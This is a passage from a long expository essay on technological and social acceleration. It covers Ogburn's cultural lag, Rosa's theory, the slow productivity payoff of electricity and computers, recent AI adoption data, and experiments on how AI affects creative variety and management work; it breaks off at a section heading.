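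Ogburn thought that the United States had needed workers' compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870 and got them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. The end date is fairly solid, since five states had laws in force at the start of 1912 and 42 of the 48 had them by the end of 1921. The start date is a judgement about when the law should have changed, and someone who disliked these laws would see no lag at all. Germany passed its law in the 1880s, so the machines alone did not determine the delay. The single figure of fifty years also leaves out the pattern of adoption, in which the American states were very slow to begin and then quick to finish.

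Ogburn thought that only some parts of culture lag behind technology. Art serves aesthetic desires, he wrote, and can change a great deal while technology stands still, so slow-changing art is not necessarily lagging. He worried more about law, government and the family. If technology kept accelerating, he expected lags to accumulate, perhaps until people changed many institutions at once in something like a revolution. Events would then seem to support the narrow claim for a long time before suddenly supporting the wide one.

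### Rosa's three accelerations

In Ogburn's account technology mostly leads and society follows, but the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks that each drives the other. In *What is Social Acceleration?* (2013), Rosa distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication, production and other goal-directed processes. The acceleration of social change means that jobs, families, habits and artistic styles stay the same for shorter and shorter periods. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more into a day.

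Rosa measures social change by borrowing the idea of a shrinking present, where the "present" is the period over which past experience remains a reliable guide to the future. Rosa (2011), in *Aceleración social*, applies this to work. In premodern societies a son took over his father's occupation, in the industrial age people typically chose one occupation and kept it, and now many change occupation several times.

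The faster pace of life is more puzzling, because faster machines should leave people with more free time. Rosa argues that the amount people do has grown more than the speed at which they do it. If travel becomes twice as fast but people travel three times as far, they spend 50% more time travelling.

Rosa connects the three in a loop. New technology changes how people work and communicate, people hurry because they fear falling behind, and hurried people want technology that saves time. He says three outside forces keep the loop going: economic competition, the division of society into specialised systems, and a culture in which a good life means having as many experiences as possible before death.

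If the loop works, it supports both parts of the wide claim. Technology would speed up social life, and a faster social life would create demand for more technology.

The main objection to Rosa is that he treats acceleration as universal. Torres (2026), in *Theorizing Social Acceleration*, finds the theory valuable but considers this a serious weakness, because the pace of life differs between age groups, classes, occupations, and town and country. Time diaries, in which people record what they do through the day, suggest that part of Rosa's loop can be missing even in a rich country. As broadband and smartphones spread in Britain between 2000 and 2014–15, the share of people who said they always felt rushed fell, and people did not fit more activities into a day or spend more of their time multitasking.

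The diaries don't refute Rosa's claim that technology changes jobs and families faster than it used to. Rosa admits that this claim is hard to test, because sociologists don't agree on how to define social change (one historian he cites distinguishes nineteen kinds) or how to measure its rate.

### Electric motors in old factories

In the nineteenth century, a typical large factory had one steam engine, which turned a long iron shaft running through the building. Belts connected the shaft to every machine, so the machines had to stand within reach of the belts, often on several floors. The whole system turned even if only a few machines were in use.

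The first power stations opened in the early 1880s. A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor still had the same shafts, belts and floor plan, so the saving was mostly in fuel. Many owners thought that saving wasn't worth the trouble. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899.

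A later arrangement, group drive, used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Owners could often add these motors to the equipment they already had. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Without heavy overhead shafts, the building could be lighter and have a single storey. A manager could also rearrange one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and capital.

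Electricity took about forty years to change American factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1% a year for three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which makes a common cause likely, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

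Factories were slow to adopt electricity partly because those built for steam still worked, and it rarely paid to tear one down before it wore out. Electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because political changes let utilities escape regulation by individual towns and build regional networks. Ford also helped adoption by explaining its assembly methods to other manufacturers.

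David and Wright give almost equal weight to wages. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more in real terms than it had ten years before. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers, which suited electrified plants, because one unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow. The surge of the 1920s therefore depended on an immigration policy unrelated to electrification, and the "delay" of electricity might have looked longer if Congress had acted ten years later.

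The surge was also uneven, with productivity rising over the decade by 76% in manufacturing but only 14% in farming. Electrification made one large part of the economy much more productive without raising productivity as quickly in the rest.

### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet American output per hour had grown only roughly 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. David wrote his essay on the dynamo partly to answer Solow. If computers were like electric motors, the gains would come once firms had reorganised around them.

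The gains came from about 1995 to 2004, when output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year. Some of this growth came from the factories that made computers and chips, where quality was improving very quickly, but retailers and wholesalers also became much more productive after they rebuilt their ordering and stock control around computers. In 2002 More used this episode against Kurzweil. After 2004 growth fell back to about its old rate, which neither man had predicted. Reorganising around computers seems to have raised productivity over a decade without permanently raising its growth rate.

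Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained the delay more exactly in their 2021 paper "The Productivity J-Curve". When a firm adopts a major new technology, it also has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and often invent new products. These are investments, but national statistics mostly don't count them as such, so the firm appears to use more labour to produce the same output or less.

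Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 machines a year. For one year, ten of the workers plan a new layout instead of making machines. Output falls to 90 machines with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new layout is worth as much as ten machines, the factory has produced as much value as before. The next year, all 100 workers use the new layout and make 115 machines. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 machines to 115, although the factory has improved by only 15% since the start. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, like the letter J.

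Across a whole economy, measured productivity is too low while firms are rapidly increasing this uncounted investment, and too high later, when they use what they have built up and add to it more slowly. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated that counting the investments that went with computer hardware and software would have made the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than the official figure.

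That is a large correction, and it relies on stock prices. The value of the hidden investments was inferred from how much more investors would pay for firms that had made them, and some of that extra value could come from market power or optimism. The J-curve explains only part of Solow's paradox. If the hidden investments are real, computers changed firms earlier than the statistics showed, but firms still had to spend years making those investments.

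### Are adoption times shrinking?

Kurzweil answered such examples in his exchange with More by saying that adoption was accelerating "along with everything else". He measured the time from a technology's invention to its use by a quarter of Americans. Rosa quotes similar figures. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet made its 50-millionth connection in barely four years.

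These numbers depend heavily on the starting date. The count for radio begins with its invention at the end of the nineteenth century, although regular broadcasting began only around 1920. The count for the internet begins when the public started to use it, although researchers had connected the first computers of its forerunner in 1969. If we count from 1920 for radio and 1969 for the internet, radio took less than 20 years and the internet more than 25.

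Households can buy a radio without reorganising anything, so a better test for firms is how long a technology took to raise productivity across much of an economy.

| Technology | Start | Clear rise in productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1850 | More than 80 years |
| Electricity in American factories | First power stations, about 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
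| Computers in the United States | First commercial machines, 1951 | 1995 | About 44 years |
| The same, from the microprocessor | 1971 | 1995 | About 24 years |

Kurzweil's claim holds if we count from the microprocessor, but not from the first commercial computers. Either way, three technologies are too few to establish a trend.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries for "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. This speedup is good evidence for Kurzweil's side because it doesn't rest on a few famous gadgets.

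But a country counts as having adopted the telephone once its ministries and a few hotels have one, even if hardly anyone else can make a call. Comin and Martí Mestieri therefore also estimated how intensively countries eventually used each technology. In "If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?" (2018), they found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. In their model, these two changes account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Even when a technology arrives sooner, it can still take a long time to change how most people work.

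### AI in firms so far

Firms have taken up AI quickly by historical standards. According to the US Census Bureau, 3.7% of American firms were using it to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and 9.7% in August 2025. Eurostat found that among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The 2025 figure was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania.

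Surveys that ask about any use of AI give much higher numbers. For "Firm Data on AI" (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and around 70% of firms reported using AI. This differs from the Census figure partly because the surveys define use differently. A firm whose accountant sometimes uses a chatbot to edit an email may count as a user in one survey and not in the other.

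The same survey suggests that most of this use was shallow. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of the firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives forecast that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is under half a percentage point a year, which would matter to an economy growing at 2% but is far less than a singularity would imply.

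Executives may not notice small effects, so payroll records are a useful check. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's 2025 paper, "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", linked such records to a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time. Their earnings and hours had not measurably changed, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 1%.

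Kristina McElheran and colleagues found signs of a J-curve in a 2025 study of American manufacturers. Productivity tended to fall at first when firms adopted AI, and it fell most at older firms. Factory owners had a similar experience when they had to fit electric motors into buildings designed for steam. Most of the study's data came from before 2022, so they cover AI that predicts demand or inspects parts, not AI that writes or plans.

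All these figures lag behind the technology. The executives were describing three years in which the tools changed greatly, and a firm that began to use AI agents in 2026 would hardly appear in the figures. The figures fit the early years of electrification well, but they would look much the same if AI were never going to have a large effect, and nobody can tell from the first few years which is the case.

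### Law and government under pressure

Governments can change rules in weeks, although workers' compensation took the United States about half a century. Before 2020 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, generally paid for video appointments only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to make the call. Video calls had been cheap for more than a decade. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the government let patients call from home wherever they lived. Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote appointments in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020.

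Much of the long delay before 2020 was therefore not technical, because doctors and patients could use telemedicine almost as soon as the rules and payments allowed it and they had a strong reason to. The pandemic gave them that reason, which better video software had not been enough to do. Practice changed quickly in the emergency, but Congress then spent years renewing the rules for short periods instead of deciding whether to keep the change.

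Rosa is pessimistic about governments in general. He thinks the pace of business, technology and culture threatens to overburden democracy, whose procedures take time. An institution that does not accelerate with the rest is an important exception to his loop. Torres notes that people in Latin America often want political change to come faster, especially when it concerns rights and social justice. Although slow procedures protect some people from hasty decisions, they also make others wait for what they are owed.

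### Machines that can help to reorganise

In these cases, reorganisation took decades when firms had to replace long-lived equipment or when legislatures saw no urgent reason to act. It went faster when firms were building new plants anyway, when labour became expensive, or when there was an emergency. These causes are more useful for thinking about AI than the average of 40 or 45 years, which combines very different obstacles.

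With both electricity and computers, people in each firm had to work out what the new technology was good for and then teach one another. Unlike earlier tools, AI can do some of that work itself. To the extent that past delays came from a shortage of people who knew what to do, future delays will probably be shorter than past ones.

How much time AI saves depends on what else the firm is waiting for. Suppose a manufacturer needs six years to plan a new way of working and train its staff, and another six before its old plant wears out. If these happen one after the other, the change takes twelve years, and AI that cuts planning and training to one year reduces the total to seven. But if the firm plans and trains while the old plant wears out, the change takes six years with or without AI.

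A new firm has no old plant to replace, so it can adopt a new method at once and compete with older firms. Courts and legislatures face no such competition. AI could draft a workers' compensation law in a minute, but drafting difficulties did not cause the fifty-year delay that Ogburn described. Germany's law was available to copy for about 25 years before the American states passed theirs.

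## Experiments on AI and creative work

An experiment on creative work can be finished in days, while firms and legislatures can take decades to reorganise. Most of these experiments use short stories, product ideas or pictures, and measure how good each work is and how varied a group's works are. Variety matters for acceleration because near copies add little. Researchers call a fall in variety "homogenisation", even when each work is as good as before or better.

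### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those written alone. Usefulness meant roughly whether the story could become a publishable book.

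Most of the gain went to writers who had scored poorly on a verbal creativity test, in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. Their novelty scores rose by 10.7%, which put them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories.

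Quality and variety can move in opposite directions because writers choose their plots separately, while variety depends on everyone's choices. Suppose many writers choose evenly among ten plots, and readers rate their stories 5 out of 7 on average. An AI then suggests the same eleventh plot to every writer who asks, and readers rate those stories 6.

| Share of writers using the AI | Average rating | Chance that two random stories have different plots |
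|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 90% |
| 10% | 5.1 | 91% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 73% |
| 100% | 6.0 | 0% |

Each writer does better by using the AI, whatever the others do. The first few writers to use it even add variety, because the plot it gives them is new. But if everyone uses it, readers get the same plot every time. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma.

The last column follows a general formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. If a share x of people use the AI, the expected difference between two random works is

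D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + 2x(1 − x)D_HA + x²D_A

Here D_H is the average difference between two unaided works, D_A is the difference between two works made with AI, and D_HA is the difference between an unaided work and one made with AI. In the example these are 0.9, 0 and 1. Homogenisation at full adoption therefore depends on whether D_A is smaller than D_H, which only an experiment can show.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI working alone was about as creative as people. People with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it, which puts the average AI user ahead of about 61% of those without it. Their ideas were less varied by 0.86 standard deviations, though that estimate rests on only six observations. Because creativity and variety are measured in different units, comparing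 the two numbers can't show that the loss in variety outweighs the gain in creativity.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The models' ideas were less varied in all five, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Using several companies' chatbots may not add much variety. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different chatbots matched or beat people on individual tasks but gave answers very similar to one another's. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports preliminary signs that people's ideas stay more uniform after they stop using the AI.

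### Experiments that found more variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants to more than 800 people in over 40 countries, then asked them for an idea of their own. Seeing many AI ideas made people's own ideas more varied as a group, but not more creative. Both results differ from Doshi and Hauser's. One possible reason is that these participants read AI ideas as examples, while Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for a starting point and then stayed close to it.

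In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) passed stories around networks of people, GPT-4o agents or both for 25 rounds. All the networks began with the same story about John, whose cat has been playing with his lost key. Raters found the stories by AI alone the most creative, giving them 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for those by people alone. The AI stories were also the most varied on average, but they became less varied over time as more of them were set in space. Mixed networks had the most varied stories by the end, though raters scored them no higher than those by people alone.

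People wrote the least varied stories in this experiment because they stayed close to the original, with many keeping John, the cat and the key to the end. When people start from an open prompt instead, their work tends to vary more than the AI's. Whether AI reduces variety therefore depends partly on what people would have done without it.

Homogenisation also depends on how the AI is set up. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) follows Doshi and Hauser's design but takes the plot ideas from ten different AI personas. The resulting stories were at least as varied as those written without AI. Nguyen and colleagues used five models and a pool of personas, which also raised variety in most of their settings. Homogenisation is therefore avoidable, but most people use a chatbot with its default settings and have little reason to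 care whether their story resembles other people's.

### Which steps people keep

Three experiments published in late 2026 compared ways of dividing the work between people and AI. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. Some students planned the story and let the AI write it, some worked with the AI throughout, and some could only approve or reject what the AI produced.

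| How students worked | Similarity of the stories in the group |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.647 |
| Student plans, AI writes | 0.710 |
| Together throughout | 0.743 |
| AI does everything, student approves | 0.779 |

Stories in the last group mixed the most genres, but in similar ways. Raters found them the least interesting of all the groups' stories, and less interesting than the same students' unaided stories. The model was old by 2026, so the finding on quality may not hold for newer models.

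*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared stories produced by people, AI agents (GPT-4 Turbo) and mixes of the two. Each story passed along a chain of six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. All-AI chains scored 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and 0.19 for variety, while all-human chains scored 4.35 and 0.53. When a person wrote the plan and AI agents did the rest, the stories were about as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. When people did the revising, variety rose but creativity fell. A human draft or review made much less difference to variety.

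The researchers had trouble keeping AI out of the human chains. They discarded 40 of 467 stories, some because participants admitted to using AI or had entered text without typing it. Several people in different chains had also submitted the same off-topic story about a dragon and a world without pain, which the team suspected came from an outside source.

Nguyen and colleagues found that variety depended more on who wrote the final version than on who supplied the ideas. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final version, scientific hypotheses were more varied than unaided ones, and stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing, variety was lower. The writing may have mattered more because the stories were only three to five sentences long, so wording accounted for much of their variety. Li and colleagues' planners, by contrast,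 could decide the characters and conflict of a longer story.

These results suggest a trade-off between speed and variety in art. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the quickest method, copying the AI's answer, produced the highest average quality but the greatest loss of variety. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, human planning took no more time overall than approving the AI's work, but only one story was being written. If an AI can write a thousand stories in the time a person needs to plan one, human planning would limit how quickly stories are produced.

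### Can people tell, and which do they prefer?

Most readers can't reliably identify AI poetry. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, 1,634 people tried to tell poems by famous poets from ChatGPT 3.5's imitations and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the imitations higher, perhaps because they were easier to understand. The same year, about 11,000 readers of the blogger Scott Alexander tried to tell AI pictures from human ones in a set of 50, and the median score was 60%. Alexander had left out pictures with obvious AI faults, so the test was harder than spotting AI pictures in everyday life.

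In 2025, the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos reported that 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell AI songs from human ones. Listeners had to classify three tracks correctly to pass, and someone guessing at random would fail seven times out of eight. The result is evidence that people can't easily tell the difference, but it is less dramatic than the 97% figure suggests.

Expert readers are a harder test of AI writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired writers with master's degrees in creative writing from leading American programmes. The writers and three chatbots produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 of the writers and 516 other college-educated people compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing which were by AI.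 For 30 of the authors, the team also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI, converted from the study's odds ratios.

| | Trained writers: quality | Trained writers: style | Other readers: quality | Other readers: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions and examples | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

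Experts disliked what the AI wrote when it was given only instructions, partly because of faults such as clichés. Fine-tuning removed those faults, and the experts then preferred the AI's writing to the human writers' work, by a modest margin in quality and a large one in style. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers would have charged for a whole novel, not counting the human work of turning raw output into a novel.

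This is strong evidence that AI can write a good page in somebody else's voice. The human writers were imitating too, which may not be what they do best. In *A simple question about AI and art*, Mauk asks why nearly all attempts to prove that AI can write literature use short excerpts that imitate particular professionals. A novel also needs a plot and characters that hold up over hundreds of pages, and an excerpt can hide whether they do.

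StoryScope, a study of whole short stories, turned more than 10,000 published stories into prompts for five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then compared the stories' narratives instead of relying on word choice. The differences were easy to find, as the 404 Media headline *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* suggests. These models weren't fine-tuned on one author's work, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Fine-tuning may let AI imitate a style convincingly before it can tell a story in a human way.

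### When readers know who made it

Blind tests hide whether AI was involved, which audiences usually know. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In each comparison, everyone read the same text, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had written it or helped. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when readers believed AI was involved, according to Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. Much of the drop seemed to occur because the writing felt less authentic. Li, Liang and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop for essays and stories when readers learned that AI had supplied new content (*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*).

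These experiments can test the argument of "Can Computers Create Art?", a 2018 essay by Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist who studies art. Hertzmann argued that art is an interaction between social agents. People make art to communicate, show what they can do and form relationships, and audiences respond to the person as well as the object. In his view, software can be an artist's tool, as a camera is, but it is not an artist as long as nobody regards it as a social being.

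If Hertzmann is right, people should value a text less when they learn that no person wrote it, partly because it loses authenticity. Both predictions hold, but a penalty of 6.2% is small for something so central to art. It is also smaller than the gains of 8% to 9% in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, although the two studies used different scales. A writer who used AI and admitted it might still be rated higher than one who worked without it.

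Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They let people read part of it, told some of them that AI had written it, and asked how much money or time they would give up to read the ending. Those who were told rated the story lower but were willing to give up as much money or time as the others.

Hertzmann could reply that these experiments test the weakest form of his argument, because the supposed human author is a stranger. Someone who has followed a singer for ten years has a relationship with that singer, and would probably mind much more if the next album turned out to be by a machine. An experiment that withheld the singer's name could not measure this effect, because it depends on listeners knowing who the singer is.

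The opposite reply is that the preference will fade. Michigan Ross notes that attitudes were shifting during the research, and that the penalty might persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common. Hertzmann acknowledged that people might come to treat fairly simple machines as social beings. Many nineteenth-century critics thought photography too mechanical to be art, and few people think so now. But photography gained acceptance partly because people came to see the photographer as an artist, which fits Hertzmann's argument. Chess is another reason to doubt that the preference will fade, since audiences still follow human players even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

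The answer matters because works that must come from people could remain a bottleneck even if machines produced everything else. Raj also points out, in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the label experiments are not evidence about the quality of AI writing, since all participants read the same text.

### Machines left to run alone

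Machines can speed up art without waiting for people only if they can keep producing new things by themselves. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, tested this with a loop in which one model drew a picture from a text, a second described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from the description. They ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs.

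One run began with a prime minister poring over documents about a fragile peace deal. The image changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room with nobody in it. Other runs ended in stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the endings into 12 motifs and called them "visual elevator music". *'Visual elevator music'* (Elgammal, 2026) brought the study to a wider audience in January 2026 and concluded that AI was already causing cultural stagnation.

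Such a loop inevitably loses some detail. If each round preserved 90% of what made a scene distinctive, only 12% would be left after 20 rounds. Elgammal accepts that this would happen with people too, and psychologists have long known that stories passed from person to person drift towards what people expect. The experiment had no human chain for comparison, so it can't show that machines are worse than people.

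The count of 12 groups also deserves less weight than the pictures, because the method behind it sorts any collection into groups and stops when finer sorting adds little. It would produce a number even for a very varied collection. A few of the groups are broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting".

More randomness made each step larger but led to the same motifs. Four image generators combined with four captioning models also drifted to generic pictures. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that longer prompts did not prevent this, and that runs of up to 1,000 rounds sometimes jumped from one generic motif to another. Hintze largely blames the training data, because the pictures reflect what people most often photograph.

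These were small, older models, but newer ones show some of the same tendencies. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 drew "marriage" three times, with recurring rings and hearts, and "freedom" with open arms or released birds. Other models drew the same ideas differently.

*IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts can make single ideas more novel, but that ideas from different models still cluster around digital technology. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports more success with a technique that pushes answers away from the consensus. The technique raised variety by 85% to 167%, and users also found the results more coherent and useful, though the study had only 16 users.

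No step in the loop selected interesting pictures over dull ones. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) examines Picbreeder, a system that does have selection. From 2008 to about 2016, people used the Picbreeder website to breed abstract pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of random variations. They could publish the results for others to continue. The researchers rebuilt the system with AI agents in place of the users and gave the agents no goal except their own preferences.

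The agents produced new and recognisable pictures. When they acted at random a quarter of the time, variety rose without lowering the score for recognisable objects. Using a thousand different personalities increased variety further, but also filled the collection with nondescript, noisy images. Agents that could look back ten steps did worse than those that could look back only one.

Earle and colleagues still found the human collection more evocative and diverse, and people had taken bigger leaps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a line bred by the agents reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Selection seems to let machines explore further than the captioning loop did, but not yet as far as a crowd of people with different tastes.

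### New movements and lasting works

No experiment of this kind could detect a new artistic movement. A movement needs artists who build on one another's work and an audience that learns to like it, which usually takes years. Shiiku and colleagues came closest because they ran 25 rounds, but each person contributed only once and could not earn a reputation.

Average ratings may even undervalue a new style. Many critics mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874, and a panel of paid strangers would probably have rated the paintings poorly too. An experiment that favored high average scores would tend to reject equally unfamiliar work by an AI.

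Homogenisation in these experiments doesn't rule out a new artistic movement. Variety could fall among thousands of ordinary stories while a few people used the same tools to invent a new form. A set of stories can also be very varied without containing anything that other writers want to imitate.

Finding out whether a work lasts takes even longer. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime and became a classic only in the 1920s, some 70 years after publication. Researchers could ask new readers to rate the same human and AI stories every ten years, but the oldest stories in these experiments are only a few years old.

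## Experiments on AI and management

Management, unlike fiction, leaves no finished work that strangers can rate. The job has five parts: analysing, deciding, coordinating people, persuading them and answering for results. If a manager wants to close a bakery's night shift, for example, somebody has to work out what the shift costs, choose between closing it and shrinking it, draw up new rotas, win over the staff who will lose their night pay, and take the blame if there is no bread in the morning. AI could speed up these five parts by very different amounts.

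If the change takes 20 working days, eight might go on analysis, two on the decision, six on the rotas and four on talks with the staff. AI that does the analysis in an hour cuts the total to about 12 days, and if it also does the rotas in an hour, the total falls to about six. Answering for the results adds no time, but it affects who decides. An owner who has to repay the bakery's loan may refuse to let software choose.

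Management might accelerate, as art might, and it also limits most other activities. A novelist can write without a manager, but a film studio or a chip factory needs people to choose projects, hire staff and settle disputes.

### What better management achieved without AI

The best evidence on management before AI comes from textile mills near Mumbai. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in which randomly chosen plants received five months of free consulting. The consultants taught routines such as recording defects, tracking stock and holding daily quality meetings. Control plants received only a diagnosis of their problems.

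In their final results, published in 2013, Bloom and colleagues reported that productivity in the advised plants rose by 17% in the first year and that the plants' owners had opened more plants within three years. Innovation Growth Lab's database of such trials lists a fall of about a third in defects and an increase in annual profit of about $325,000. At full price, the consulting would have cost about $250,000 and paid for itself in roughly nine months. The sample was only 17 firms, though the researchers collected detailed data on each plant over time.

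The owners had passed up these gains mostly because they lacked information. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, many owners knew about simple practices such as measuring defects but doubted these would raise profits, and they often had never heard of the less common practices. Plants rarely adopted the more complex practices after a diagnosis alone and usually needed someone to help put them in place.

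Badly managed mills had survived for years despite competition, although Kurzweil told More that organisations unable to master change would not thrive. Better-run rivals could not easily expand to replace them, because their owners had limited time and seldom trusted managers from outside the family. The number of male relatives available to run plants predicted a firm's size better than its management quality did. When the researchers returned about eight years after the trial, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices, often after a manager left, but were still better run than the control plants.

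AI could make the missing information almost free. The trial gives less reason to expect AI to make owners delegate, or to keep a routine going after the person who championed it leaves.

### Product teams at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could replace a colleague. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

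| Who worked on the proposal | Gain in average quality over one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also supplied some of the missing partner's knowledge. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose marketable ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. This could save a lot of coordination, since the company's executives had complained that the two departments struggled even to find time to meet.

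The case for giving AI to existing pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI did somewhat better than pairs without it on both measures in the table, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

AI did not help people choose the best of their ideas. Everyone listed five ideas and chose one to develop, so a random pick would be the best one 20% of the time. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who used AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree too readily, and that people may judge an idea less well when they haven't fully worked it out themselves. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better.

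For a whole company, this could move the bottleneck from writing proposals to choosing among them. If 100 employees used to write 50 proposals a month in pairs and now write 100 alone, the directors have twice as many to read and no more money to spend. The proposals are better on average, but products reach the shops faster only if the directors also choose faster.

The experiment lasted one day and ended with a written proposal, and most of the people paired together didn't know each other. Participants had only an hour's training in using a model that is now old, so the gains in analysis and writing could well be larger today.

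### Advice for Kenyan business owners

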